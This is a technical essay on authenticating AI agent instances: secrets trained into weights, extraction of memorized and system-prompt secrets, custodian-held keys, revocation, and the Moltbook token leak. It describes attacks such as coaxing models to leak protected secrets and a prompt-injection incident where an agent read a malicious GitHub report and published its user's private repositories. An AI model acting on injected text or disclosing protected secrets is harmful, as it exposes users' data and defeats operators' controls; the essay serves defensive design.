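An impostor who learns the trigger-response pairs doesn't need a copy of the model. A short program can store the pairs in a table and return the right response to each trigger, while any model or person handles the rest of the conversation. On the pairs it has, the impostor passes as reliably as a member, and often more reliably, because a table lookup avoids the recall errors a model can make.

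Researchers have known for years that a model can reveal strings from its training data. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained small models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company, and recovered three of the ten credit card and social security numbers in the emails. In another test, they compressed a model to 8 bits per weight and could still extract a number they had planted.

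The only defence that eliminated the problem was differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can affect the model. It is little use for protecting a recognition secret, because it works by preventing the model from remembering the secret, and the developer wants the model to remember it.

More recent work has recovered much longer texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports getting two entire novels, nearly word for word, out of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The researchers tried only 14 books on four models and don't claim that their results apply to memorization in general. Famous novels also probably appear in training data many times, in whole or in part, while a group's secret would not.

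A model can memorize a short secret after very few repetitions if the training requires it. In the bank experiment, the median code reached the highest possible exposure after 16 appearances when the model had to produce it from memory. When the customer's message already contained the code, the model learned to copy it instead, and the median exposure was still below 1.2, close to chance, after 64 appearances. Schwarzschild and colleagues found the same contrast in a model that reads screenshots. Codes hidden during training reached the maximum exposure after four appearances, while visible codes had an exposure of 1.39 after 128.

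A developer who trains a model to repeat a secret from its instructions may therefore leave hardly any trace of the secret in the weights. But with a trigger-response pair, the model has to memorize the connection, because the trigger doesn't contain the response.

The same number of repetitions may lead to stronger memorization in one training run than in another. In the bank experiment, codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every other code appeared four times, and 13.29 when some of the others appeared more often. A developer who tests one planted secret alone could therefore underestimate how well a model will memorize it alongside others.

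These exposure tests supplied the context in which each code had appeared, which amounts to sending the trigger, so they do not show that an outsider could discover it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, a 2026 study, examined a model with a planted reaction to Harry Potter fans. Only one of the model's 512 unprompted outputs was related to the hidden behaviour, and that output would not have triggered it. However, someone with a copy of the weights can generate millions of outputs. At the same rate, a million would include about 2,000 related ones, although the thief would still have to recognise them.

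#### Models trained to keep a secret

A developer can also train a model to deny that it has a secret. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) made three kinds of model to test how well this works. The first gave advice that assumed the user was a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denied knowing the user's gender. The second followed an encoded instruction without revealing it, and the third gave hints about a secret word but never said it. A smaller auditor model then tried to guess each secret from the answers.

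For the first two kinds of model, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time with the best techniques. For the secret word, every technique was largely ineffective on its own, though some combinations did notably better. Training a model to refuse therefore protects some secrets much better than others.

The 90% figure doesn't directly measure the risk to a long random secret. The auditor knew what kind of secret to look for, and random guessing would have gotten the user's gender right half the time. The encoded instruction was in the model's input, not its weights, and the auditor had five guesses at its meaning. However, the best techniques need more control over a model's input than some chat services allow, and a thief who runs a stolen copy has full control.

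Questioning can still extract a secret that is kept in the agent's instructions instead of its weights. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) tested 363 models available through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. Each model's instructions contained a secret and an order to protect it, and 296 models (82%) disclosed the secret. The study does not claim that 82% of all models would do so, or that these models would reveal more sensitive information as readily. It also cautions that a model that kept the secret in the tests may not be robust.

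A group can run a similar audit on its own model before relying on a trained secret. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) provides a useful design. The researchers planted invented 16-character secrets by fine-tuning and then applied as many as four levels of refusal training. They counted a leak only if the whole secret appeared in the output, in plain text or a common encoding. An audit also needs a comparison with strings that the model never saw in training. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) explains that a capable model will repeat almost any text in its prompt, so repetition alone does not show that it memorized anything. If an audit finds no leak, a longer or different search might still find one.

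#### When only some of the pairs leak

An impostor doesn't need all the pairs, because a verifier that tolerates members forgetting some pairs also tolerates an impostor missing some. The figures below assume that the verifier chooses triggers at random and the impostor never guesses correctly.

| Share of pairs the impostor has | Passes with 5 matches of 20 | Passes with 10 matches of 40 |
|---|---|---|
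| 10% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 59% | 56% |
| 50% | 99% | 99.97% |

Asking more questions at the same pass rate helps against an impostor that has a tenth of the pairs, but hardly helps against one that has a quarter. Raising the pass rate would help more, but members that have lost pairs in fine-tuning would then fail more often. This is another reason for the verifier to stop using a pair after sending it to anyone.

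### Genome, brain, weights and memory

A fairy-wren chick learns its password from the female that raises it, so copying the chick's genome would not copy the password. If someone cloned a chick and another female incubated the egg, the clone should beg with that female's note and match the note of the original chick's mother less closely. The clone would inherit the ability to learn a note, and perhaps the general shape shared by all the species' B elements.

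Copying a model's weights is like copying the brain of a chick that has already learned its note. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines memorization as the encoding of particular training sequences in the weights. If the recognition secret is one of those sequences, anyone who copies the weights gets the secret without repeating the training, whereas a cuckoo would have to learn the wren's note for itself.

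Running a model doesn't change its weights unless someone trains it again, so what an instance learns after training is usually stored elsewhere. A thief who copies only the weights therefore gets what the model learned in training, but no record of what the original instance has done since.

| What someone copies | What comes with it | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| A wren's genome | The ability to learn a note | The note the bird learned |
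| A recording of a chick's begging | The note | The chick |
| A list of trigger-response pairs | The answers to those triggers | The model |
| A model's weights | What the model learned in training, including a trained secret | Later conversations, notes, instructions and keys |
| Weights, instructions and saved notes | What the instance has recorded since training too | Keys and account access held elsewhere |

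An operator could give each instance a secret after training and store it in the instance's notes, so that a thief with only the weights would fail the check. But notes are ordinary data, and a backup of the whole system includes both. The model also has to read the secret to use it, so an outsider may be able to get the model to reveal it, as happened with most of the models in the OpenRouter tests.

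Memories that keep accumulating give somewhat better protection. Suppose a thief copies an instance and all its notes on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the original exchanges messages with another member. On Thursday that member can ask about Wednesday's messages, and the copy won't know the answer. The check works until the thief copies the notes again or reads the messages in transit. It also requires the two members to have some recent history together, so it can't be used when they first meet.

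### A separate secret for each instance

If the problem is that all instances share one secret, an operator could train a different secret into each. Instance 417 would be trained only on its own responses, and a verifier would ask for those responses from any system claiming to be instance 417.

This limits the damage from a single theft. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 instances and a thief copies the weights of number 417. The copy can pass as 417 but not as any of the other 999. It has everything in its weights that 417 has, so the likelihood ratio for that name is again 1. If the thief runs 1,000 copies and each claims to be 417 as often as the original does, only one in 1,001 successful claims comes from the authorised instance. But a thief who gets into the operator's store of all 1,000 versions can pass under any of the names.

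Separate secrets also help to trace a leak, just as different sets of pairs show which recipient's copy a model came from. Designers of white-box programs do the same by giving each customer a slightly different version. Alpirez Bock and colleagues point out that tracing suits films better than payments. A film customer may deliberately share the player and will be more careful if the company can identify them. The owner of a payment app doesn't want to give it away, so tracing a stolen copy leads to the victim. For AI agents, tracing similarly helps against an operator who passes on a model without permission, but after a theft it only shows which computer to inspect. *The Blob* (2020), on programs with hidden keys, adds that if a thief can make a program much smaller, the marks that distinguish customers' versions will probably not survive.

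A verifier might notice two claimants using the name 417 at the same time. That would show that a copy exists, but since both give the right answers, the verifier can't use the secret to tell which is the original. It can turn both away, which rejects a true member, or accept both, which lets in an impostor. It won't notice the copy if the thief uses it only when 417 is idle, or if the two claimants go to different verifiers that don't compare records.

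Giving each instance a separate secret also takes more storage and work. A thousand versions of a 16-gigabyte model take up 16 terabytes, and the operator has to train and test each one. Low-rank adaptation, a common method of fine-tuning, reduces this burden by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones. Each instance's secret could then be stored in a small file loaded alongside the shared model. But a thief can copy that file too. The operator could also use the file to store an ordinary cryptographic key instead, which needs no training and never produces a wrong response.

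Operators also make copies, loading the same files again whenever they start another process. These processes all share the same secret, and giving each its own would mean training a new version every time demand rose. A thief who copies the files loads the same bytes as the operator, so no secret stored in them can show who started a process.

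## Keeping the key outside the model

A thief who loads a stolen weights file gets every secret in it, so an operator who wants to shut the thief out has to keep the recognition secret somewhere else. Usually, a custodian holds the private key of a key pair, and the agent, which never sees that key, asks the custodian for a signature whenever it needs to prove membership.

### One recognition, step by step

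Suppose agent A requests data that agent B shares only with members of B's group. Before the agents make contact, A's custodian creates a key pair, keeps the private key inside a device or service it controls, and sends the public key to the group's administrator. The administrator signs a certificate, a short statement that gives A's name, its public key and an expiry date. B can check any member's certificate with the administrator's public key.

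1. A contacts B and sends its certificate.
2. B replies with a fresh random value, the challenge.
3. A passes the challenge to its custodian, says what it wants to do, and asks for a signature.
4. The custodian checks that the request comes from a process it recognises and that its policy lets A ask B for this data.
5. The custodian signs a message that contains the challenge, B's name, the requested action and a time limit. A forwards it to B.
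6. B checks the certificate, then checks the signature against the public key in it. B also checks that the message contains its own name and the challenge it has just sent, and that neither the message nor the certificate has expired.

If A needs to know that B is a member too, they repeat the exchange with the roles swapped.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) gives a detailed version of this exchange for agents that write and publish software. At step 5, B's name is filled in by the runtime, the ordinary software that starts the agent and handles its network connections. The runtime takes the name from the live encrypted connection, much as a web browser does when a person logs in with a passkey. If the model filled in the name instead, a web page or message that the agent reads could lead it to fill in a different one.

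A stolen copy of A's weights fails at step 4. The copy can write the same request as A, but the thief's computer has no custodian to answer it, and A's custodian refuses requests from processes it doesn't recognise. The thief could sign with a new key, but the administrator has not certified it. Reusing an old signature from A fails because it contains an old challenge. If the thief poses as another server and gets A to sign B's challenge, B rejects the signed message because it names that server instead of B.

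The thief now needs access to the custodian as well as the weights. In the formula for the false acceptance rate, q becomes the share of impostors that can get the custodian to sign. When 9,000 of 10,000 claimants were copies and a trained trigger was the only check, one pass in ten came from an authorised instance. If 1% of those copies can get the custodian to sign, 90 of them pass, and about 92% of passes come from authorised instances.

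### A token, a key service or a chip

The simplest secret outside the weights is a bearer token, a string such as an API key that works for whoever presents it. Operators put tokens in configuration files or in the agent's prompt, so someone who steals only the weights doesn't get them. Bearer tokens need no special hardware, and many services accept them.

But a token is even easier to copy than a model, because it is only a few dozen characters long. Ganesan describes a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of Nx, a software development tool, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The malware also ran AI tools on those machines to search for more secrets. As with a password, any false verifier that receives a token can use it.

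The key must therefore be non-exportable as well as outside the weights, so that someone who controls the agent's computer cannot take it and use it elsewhere.

Otsuka and colleagues describe vaults that give the agent only a reference to a credential. When the agent needs to call a service, the vault makes the call itself or returns a short-lived token for that one call. If an outsider tricks the agent into revealing its whole prompt, they learn only the reference. The credential can still be exported, but a thief has to break into the vault to get it.

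A key service goes further and eliminates long-lived tokens. The best-known standard is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone, which gives identities to running programs. Its reference software, SPIRE, runs on each machine. When a process asks for a credential, SPIRE checks details such as the user account it runs under, the packaged files it started from and the cloud machine it is on. If these match a registered entry, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate or token. Two processes with such certificates can recognise each other directly, without a shared secret. Otsuka and colleagues report that the company Block already runs SPIFFE in production, together with related standards.

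This suits an operator with many instances, because each new one gets its credential automatically. But the process usually receives the private key along with its certificate, so malicious code inside the process can copy both. If certificates last an hour, a thief who copies one at a random moment can use it for half an hour on average. A thief who stays on the machine can keep copying new ones.

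A key held in hardware is the hardest to steal, because the chip creates the key and signs messages on request but has no command for reading the private key out. Many computers already contain a suitable chip, such as a Trusted Platform Module or Apple's Secure Enclave. Ganesan's design gives each agent a separate hardware-held key for each service it uses, so a credential for one service doesn't work at another. After a successful check, the service issues a short-lived token that works only with that key.

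| Custody | Does a copy of the agent's files include the key? | Can a thief use it on another machine? | Main advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearer token in a file or prompt | Yes | Yes, until the token expires or someone cancels it | Simple and widely accepted |
| Short-lived credential from a key service | Not normally, but code in the running process can copy it | Usually, until it expires | Automatic for large numbers of instances |
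| Key in secure hardware | No | No | Cannot be exported |

Ganesan grades key custody from level 0, for keys in ordinary software, to level 3, for keys in a protected environment that also isolates the agent's code. A cloud identity, such as one provided by SPIFFE, is level 1 if nothing else protects the key, and a dedicated chip is level 2. A verifier can then set a rule such as "publishing software requires at least level 2" without understanding every manufacturer's hardware.

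Hardware stops a thief from copying the key, but malicious code on the agent's machine can still use it by sending its own requests to the custodian. Ganesan's custodian signs only for processes it started, but most desktop operating systems can't prove which process sent a request, and an attacker with administrator rights can defeat the check. Ganesan hasn't yet built a full version of the design, so no one has measured its speed or how people cope with it.

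Agents that rely on a custodian also can't prove their membership when it is unavailable, which is about 43 minutes a month if it is down 0.1% of the time. A secret in the weights doesn't have this problem. A key in a chip is also lost when the chip breaks, so the group needs a way to enrol a replacement without letting an impostor enrol too.

### What operators use today

Most of the available figures suggest that exportable secrets are still common. Otsuka and colleagues report that 45.6% of organisations use shared API keys, citing *State of AI Agent Security 2026*, a survey report by Gravitee. Gravitee sells API management software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Such a percentage also depends heavily on who answers and how the question is worded, so it is best treated as a rough indication.

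A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, had similar results. Forty-four percent of respondents said they used or planned to use static API keys for agents, and 43% said the same of usernames and passwords.

Published code provides evidence that doesn't depend on survey answers. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools and data. It found that 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for issuing tokens with limited permissions. Another analysis found 24,008 secrets, 2,117 of them valid, in configuration files for this protocol on the public part of GitHub, a code-sharing site. The companies behind the two analyses, Astrix and GitGuardian, sell security products, but other researchers can examine public code themselves.

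### Tying a key to a particular set of weights

A custodian may recognise a process without knowing which model it runs. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that SPIFFE identifies the machine or container (a package of software that runs in isolation), not the weights. An operator could therefore swap in a different model and keep using the same key.

Attestation can prevent this. As a protected environment starts, the hardware records hashes of the software it loads and signs a report of them. The key service compares the report with a list of approved hashes and releases the key only if they match. To tie the key to a model, the approved hashes must also cover the weights. If the weights are part of the container, the container's hash covers them. If the program downloads them after it starts, it must also hash the weights file and refuse to load it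 if the hash is wrong. Hashing a 16-gigabyte model takes 16 seconds at one gigabyte per second.

Any change to a model's weights changes their hash, whereas a trained trigger can survive some changes. Each time the operator fine-tunes the model, every updated instance will be rejected until someone adds the new hash to the approved list. This also means that a thief who fine-tunes a stolen model to behave differently can't pass it off as the approved version.

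A published hash is useful only if someone checks it against the model that is running. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal that puts a hash of the model in the agent's identity document, so any change to the model invalidates the identity. Ramil and colleagues object that this hash is only a label that an outside issuer vouches for. An attacker who took over the issuer could get it to vouch for a different model.

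Their own design leaves out trusted hardware so that it can work on more machines. It compares the agent's measured behaviour with what the registered model should do. The comparison may reveal that an operator has swapped the model, but not that someone is running an exact copy.

Many operators pay a provider to run their agent's model, so they never have the weights and can't hash them. In that case, the custodian can verify only the software around the model, unless the provider supplies an attestation for the weights.

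### Why the custodian has to count

Two copies of the same model produce the same hashes. If a key service serves any environment with the approved hashes, a thief can rent suitable hardware, load the stolen weights with the approved software, and gain access to the key. Otsuka and colleagues note that people can replicate protected environments across machines, and describe how hundreds of instances could present the same credential, for example to inflate a vote among agents.

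The custodian therefore has to check who controls each environment and how many instances are using the key. It can count instances by giving each one a lease, a temporary right to request signatures. Suppose the operator authorises ten instances and each lease lasts ten minutes. The custodian renews the leases of running instances and refuses to issue an eleventh lease. If an instance crashes, its replacement may have to wait up to ten minutes for the old lease to run out. The operator could let replacements start immediately, but a thief's copy could then claim to be a replacement. The lease length is therefore a compromise between false rejection and false acceptance.

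A thief who copies a running instance with all its memory may also get its lease. The custodian can detect this by changing the lease number at each renewal. If the number is 500 when the thief makes the copy, whichever of the two renews first receives 501. When the other presents 500, two instances must be sharing one lease. The custodian can't tell from the number which is authorised, so the safe course is to suspend both until the operator has investigated.

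Ganesan's design has a counter with a related purpose. Each signature carries a number higher than the last. If a verifier receives a number that hasn't increased, it treats the key as cloned and cancels the credential. This can detect two copies of a key, but not two instances that use the same custodian, because the custodian would number their requests 42, 43 and 44 regardless of which instance sent them. The counter could also cause false alarms. If an agent sends two requests at once and number 43 arrives before number 42, a verifier that follows the rule strictly will treat the late one as a sign of cloning.

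To count instances, an operator needs an up-to-date list of them. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that only 21% of organisations keep a real-time registry of their agents. Another 32% have records that aren't real-time, and 8% have no registry.

### Secrets given after deployment

An operator can also have the custodian create a key for a single instance once it is running. Of the arrangements for AI agents, this one is most like the fairy-wren's. A copy of the weights does not include the key, just as a copy of a wren's genome does not include its mother's note.

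A new instance has no key with which to prove that it should receive one. The wren mother calls to every egg in her nest, even a cuckoo's, but a software impostor would obtain the secret at once, so the custodian has to check each instance before issuing a key. SPIRE checks the circumstances in which a process is running. Ganesan's local custodian checks whether it started the process itself.

An operator could instead give each new instance an enrolment code that works only once. If a thief uses the code first, the authorised instance's attempt fails and the operator learns that something is wrong. This helps only if someone investigates the failure instead of issuing another code.

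Keys created this way can be very short-lived. In the cloud version of Ganesan's design, a credential lasts for a single task. When work moves from a laptop to the cloud, the cloud agent gets a new credential with permissions no wider than the old one's, and the laptop's key stays on the laptop. Such short lifetimes require more enrolments. A thousand instances that each do 20 tasks a day need 20,000 credentials a day, and a weakness in the enrolment check would affect all of them.

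The resemblance to the wren ends once the secret has been delivered. A chick has to store the note in its brain, but an instance doesn't have to store its key, because the custodian can hold it.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the custodian let this key sign this message. Anything else B can conclude depends on what the custodian checks. If it checks the weights, B has evidence about the model, and if it counts instances, B has evidence that the claimant is one of a known number of them. The signature gives B no evidence about the agent's intentions.

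An attacker may be able to use the key by manipulating the agent. In a 2025 incident that Ganesan describes, someone posted a malicious report in a public GitHub repository. An agent read it, then opened its user's private repositories and published their contents. The agent had legitimate access to those repositories because one token covered everything its user could reach. Putting the key in a chip would not have prevented this, because the agent would have requested the signatures it needed, and a custodian that checked only the agent's identity would have provided them.

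Otsuka and colleagues observe that an agent's credentials stay valid throughout such an attack, so the custodian can limit the damage only if it considers the requested action as well as the credentials.

In Ganesan's design, a person sets an agent's limits in advance by signing a mandate with a passkey. The mandate states which services the agent may use, which actions it may take, and when the mandate expires. The custodian refuses requests outside it. Because the custodian runs separately from the agent, text that manipulates the agent can't switch these limits off. An agent may pass work to another agent only if its mandate allows this, and the second agent can't receive wider permissions than the first.

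Ganesan expects that a mandate naming particular repositories would have contained the GitHub attack. This judgement is based on reports of the incident, not on a test. A manipulated agent could still do harm within its mandate. For instance, if it is allowed to edit a repository, an attacker could make it insert a security flaw there.

For riskier actions, the mandate can require a person's approval each time. The custodian sends a summary of the action to the person's phone, and the approval covers only that action. This works as long as people read what they approve, and Ganesan warns that they may tire of doing so. If an agent makes 5,000 requests a day and 2% need approval, someone has to judge 100 requests a day.

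The custodian can also keep a record of every request it signs or refuses. In Ganesan's design, each entry includes a hash of the one before, so later changes are detectable. The record helps the operator find out afterwards what a manipulated agent did with its key, but it doesn't stop the agent.

The verifier also needs its own limits. B can recognise A as a member and still refuse an unusual request. If B gives every recognised member access to everything, an attacker who manipulates one member gets access to everything.

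### Deriving the weights from the key

Suzuki's blockchain agent, whose private key generates its weights, shows what a closer connection between key and model adds to an ordinary signature.

If a thief copies the weights but not the key, the copy passes the weight check but still fails, because every step the agent takes also needs a signature made with the private key. The thief can't work out the key from the weights, because the calculation that produces them is practically irreversible. Suzuki says the signature alone keeps out this kind of attacker, so the design gives the same protection here as an ordinary model with a separate key.

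The weight check stops the key's owner from replacing the network and continuing under the same identity. But this protection doesn't require the weights to come from the key. An operator could publish a hash of a trained model's weights and prove at every step that the agent was still using them. The obstacle is how much the proof would have to cover, since a model with 8 billion weights has about 19 million times as many as Suzuki's network.

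Generating the weights from the key makes theft of the key more damaging, because the thief can rebuild the entire network. With a separate key, the thief would also have to steal the model. Suzuki's prototype stores the key unencrypted on one computer rather than in protected hardware.

The blockchain itself is more useful for counting instances, because each step must continue from the last one on record. When Suzuki submitted two steps that continued from the same point, the blockchain accepted one and rejected the other. Two copies with the same key therefore can't build separate histories under one identity. This rule doesn't identify the authorised copy, since the blockchain accepts whichever valid step it processes first. The rule also depends on the shared record, so it would work equally well for a model trained in the ordinary way.

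### The standards in late 2026

Standards bodies are still adapting existing tools to agents. In a February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST asked how existing identity standards could apply to agents and whether it should organise a demonstration. It also asked for views on recording what agents do and protecting agents from manipulation through their input.

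*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a conference talk in November, reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses and describes the demonstration as a plan. NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI". In mid-November, the page offered a summary of the comments and invited more. NIST had not yet drafted a project description, so it had no finished guidance for operators to follow.

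The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is further along. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) treats agents much like other running programs. Its June 2026 revision recommends ways to combine OAuth with existing standards for program identity instead of inventing new protocols. An IETF working group has adopted the draft, and a new version called AIMS (AI Identity Management System) has replaced it. AIMS is still a draft, and Ganesan notes that it doesn't tie an agent's key to a particular device.

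The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, works mainly on how a person gives an agent permission. Otsuka and colleagues described its proposals in April 2026. In one, an agent receives a token that names both the user and the agent, so a service can tell which of them is acting. The foundation also has a standard for sending an approval request to the user's device. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that people could keep up with the requests autonomous agents would generate.

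They also found no production-ready way to prove a whole chain of permission, in which a person authorises one agent, which authorises a second, which authorises a third. A group that lets its agents delegate membership would have to design one itself. For now, it could avoid the problem by having the custodian issue a separate credential to every agent and refusing credentials that one agent has passed to another.

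## Replacing a secret that has leaked

A custodian makes a key harder to steal, but no arrangement rules out a leak. When one happens, the operator has to take six steps:

1. Detect the leak.
2. Decide which claimants it affects.
3. Revoke the leaked secret.
4. Issue a new one.
5. Tell verifiers what to reject and what to accept.
6. Check that the old secret no longer works.

The operator must also close the route through which the secret leaked before issuing a new one. Otherwise the thief can take the replacement the same way.

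### Finding the leak and the claimants it affects

A thief who copies a checkpoint leaves the original in place, so the operator may notice nothing. The best evidence is usually a log entry showing that someone read or transferred the file. An operator can also store a working decoy model next to the real checkpoint, with trigger-response pairs that no authorised instance has. Verifiers then occasionally send one of the decoy's triggers. If a claimant answers correctly, someone has taken the decoy and probably the real checkpoint too. This method won't catch a thief who runs only the real checkpoint.

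A stolen key can leave more evidence. In Ganesan's design, each signature includes a hash of the latest entry in the custodian's record, so every verifier has independent evidence of what the record contained. If a verifier holds a valid signature that the custodian never recorded, somebody else is probably using the key. Checking signatures against the record won't expose a thief who gets the custodian to sign, because those signatures are in the record.

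Someone also has to look at the evidence. Otsuka and colleagues cite the Gravitee survey, which found that organisations actively monitor or secure only 47.1% of their agents on average.

If all instances share a trained secret, a stolen checkpoint affects all of them, along with any fine-tuned or merged models that still give the responses. The damage is smaller if an outsider has only recorded some recognition checks. If 400 of the 24,576 pairs in Nasery and colleagues' model leaked, verifiers could stop using those and still have 24,176. Spare pairs don't help if a checkpoint is stolen, because it contains all of them.

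How many keys need replacing depends on what the thief reached. Ganesan's design gives each agent a separate credential for each service, so a service can revoke one without affecting the others. If 1,000 agents each use five services, one stolen key affects one of 5,000 credentials, while a break-in at the custodian may affect all of them. The operator should also look for credentials the thief obtained with the stolen key, for example by delegating to another agent, because these may stay valid after the original key is revoked.

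Verifiers may need to review everything they have allowed since the secret was stolen, so the operator has to estimate when the theft happened. Ganesan's custodian regularly changes the key that signs its records, so that someone who steals the current key can't forge entries from earlier periods. Entries from before the break-in therefore remain good evidence. A trained secret leaves no record of its use unless the operator or the verifiers keep one.

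### Replacing a secret in the weights

A trigger-response pair has no expiry date and no issuer for verifiers to consult, so the operator can revoke it only by getting every verifier to stop relying on it. The operator then trains new pairs into the model, tests it, and replaces every running instance. Retraining works best from a checkpoint saved before the old pairs were added, because a model fine-tuned from the leaked checkpoint may still respond to the old triggers.

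Verifiers may also have to raise their threshold. If the operator uses Nasery and colleagues' method, a thief with a copy of the model may be able to narrow each new response to three candidates and guess right a third of the time. If verifiers still require ten matches from 40 triggers, this thief would pass about 90% of the time without knowing any of the new pairs. Requiring 30 matches would reduce that to about once in 12 million attempts. A member that has kept 90% of its new pairs would then fail about 0.15% of the time.

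The operator has to announce the change in a way that the thief can't imitate. If verifiers check the announcement using only the old secret, the thief can forge one that makes them accept other pairs or reject true members. An operator that keeps its recognition secrets in weights therefore still needs something outside the weights, such as a signing key stored offline, to recover from a leak.

To check that the replacement worked, the operator can run a copy of the leaked checkpoint and have it claim membership at every verifier, including any that were offline when the announcement went out. Every verifier should reject it. An updated instance should then pass at the same verifiers, to show that they aren't rejecting everyone.

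### Replacing a key

The issuer of a key in custody can cancel it. In Ganesan's design, a credential becomes invalid when its mandate expires, when an administrator or the organisation's login service withdraws it, when the hardware fails a new attestation, or when the chain of records breaks. Otsuka and colleagues note that for agents that hold only a reference to a credential in a vault, revocation amounts to cancelling the reference. This is enough unless the credential itself has also leaked, in which case the operator must change it too.

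The custodian then creates a new key pair, and the administrator certifies the new public key. A signature made with the old key doesn't prove that the request to certify the new one is genuine, because the thief could sign the same request. The administrator needs separate evidence, such as the custodian's own check of the process that will use the key.

Verifiers also have to learn that the old credential is invalid. Otsuka and colleagues warn that a token may stay valid long after the reasons for issuing it have gone, and that the services accepting it typically have no direct channel to the issuer. A verifier can check with the issuer each time it sees a credential, or at intervals. Under the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol, the issuer instead notifies subscribed verifiers as soon as it withdraws access. Ganesan's custodian also receives such notices and destroys the affected keys.

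Suppose a credential has E hours left when a thief copies it, the operator takes D hours to detect the theft, and verifiers take another N hours to act on the notice. If the thief can't renew the credential, they can use it for

min(E, D + N)

hours. Faster notices reduce N, but they do nothing until somebody has detected the theft. A short lifetime limits the damage even if nobody ever does.

Finally, the operator tries the old key at each verifier, along with any access tokens that services issued before the revocation.

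### One stolen checkpoint and 1,000 instances

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 instances of one model, and a thief copies a checkpoint. The operator notices the theft after 30 days. It needs 12 hours to train and test new pairs, and can then replace 50 instances an hour. Each instance needs recognition once an hour, and the thief's copies together attempt it ten times an hour. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that anyone with a valid secret always passes and that verifiers act on notices at once. These figures are all assumed.

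If all instances share one secret in the weights, the copies pass 7,200 times before the operator notices. Verifiers can't identify the copies by their answers, since a copy and an authorised instance are equally likely to pass. Once verifiers drop the old pairs, they reject all 1,000 authorised instances along with the copies. They recognise the first 50 instances again after 13 hours and the last 50 after 32. Authorised instances go unrecognised for an average of 22.5 hours, which results in about 22,500 false rejections across the group.

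Verifiers could instead accept both old and new pairs until the operator has replaced the last instance. No member would lose recognition, but the copies would pass verification another 320 times. Dropping the old pairs at once is better only if a false acceptance does more than about 70 times as much harm as a false rejection. Verifiers could also accept the old pairs for harmless requests only. An operator that keeps a second model with different pairs ready in separate storage avoids the 12 hours of training and testing, which cuts the average outage to 10.5 hours.

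If separate keys are held outside the checkpoint, a thief who steals only the checkpoint gets no key. The thief's copies fail recognition from the start, even if nobody notices the theft, and recognition still works for all 1,000 instances. The operator has still lost control of the model but has no recognition secret to replace.

If the thief also steals one key, the operator revokes that key and issues another, while the other 999 instances keep working. If the stolen credential lasts an hour and the thief can't renew it, the thief can use it for at most an hour, even if the operator takes 30 days to notice. This limit doesn't apply to a thief who stays on the machine and keeps copying new credentials.

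| What the thief has | How long copies pass before anyone notices | Instances that need a new secret | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint with a common secret | 30 days | 1,000 | Retrain the model and replace every instance |
| Checkpoint, with separate keys in custody | Not at all | 0 | None for recognition |
| Checkpoint and one credential that lasts an hour | Up to 1 hour | 1 | Revoke one key and issue another |

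The cases in the table differ both in where the secret is kept and in how many instances share it. Giving each instance its own secret limits how many instances a theft affects, and keeping a secret with a custodian makes it quicker to replace. If all 1,000 instances shared one key held by a custodian, its theft would affect all of them, but the custodian could replace it without changing the instances. If each instance had its own trained secret, the theft of one checkpoint would affect only that instance, but the operator would have to retrain it.

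A common secret stored on many machines is also more exposed, because a thief needs to break into only one of them. Suppose each of the 1,000 machines has an independent 0.1% chance a year of losing its secret to a thief. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and with a common secret, any such theft affects all 1,000 instances. With separate secrets, the operator should still expect about one theft a year, but each affects one instance.

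### The exposed tokens at Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, stored its agents' credentials in one database. The cloud security company Wiz examined the site in early 2026 and found that the database exposed 1.5 million API tokens (*Hacking Moltbook*). Within minutes of browsing the site, Wiz found a database key in the code sent to every visitor. Publishing such a key can be safe if the database limits what the key's holder can do, but Moltbook had not set those limits. Fortune (2026) reported that anyone on the internet could read and change the platform's core data without logging in.

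The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes such a token as effectively an agent's proof of identity. Anyone with an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent. Even before the leak, the tokens were weak evidence of who was behind an account. Wiz found about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million registered agents, and the platform had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

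Wiz reported the fault at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook secured the table that held the tokens 83 minutes later, but needed three more fixes to close the remaining gaps, the last at 01:00 the next day. After the second fix, Wiz found that it could still change other users' posts. An operator that tested only whether outsiders could read the tokens would have missed this problem.

Closing a database stops further copying but does not cancel tokens already copied. Wiz says it deleted the data it accessed, but another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same fault independently, so a thief could have too. Wiz's timeline covers the repair of the database and does not mention replacing the tokens. Reworked's *Moltbook, "the homepage for the agent internet"* reports that Moltbook temporarily went offline and forced a reset of every agent's key, which would have made copied tokens useless.

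Issuing new tokens safely was difficult because each agent's record also contained the codes for registering it and claiming ownership. If Moltbook had given new tokens to anyone with those codes, a thief who had copied the codes could have obtained the tokens. Some private messages also contained keys for OpenAI's services. Resetting Moltbook's tokens would not have affected those keys, so their owners had to cancel them separately.

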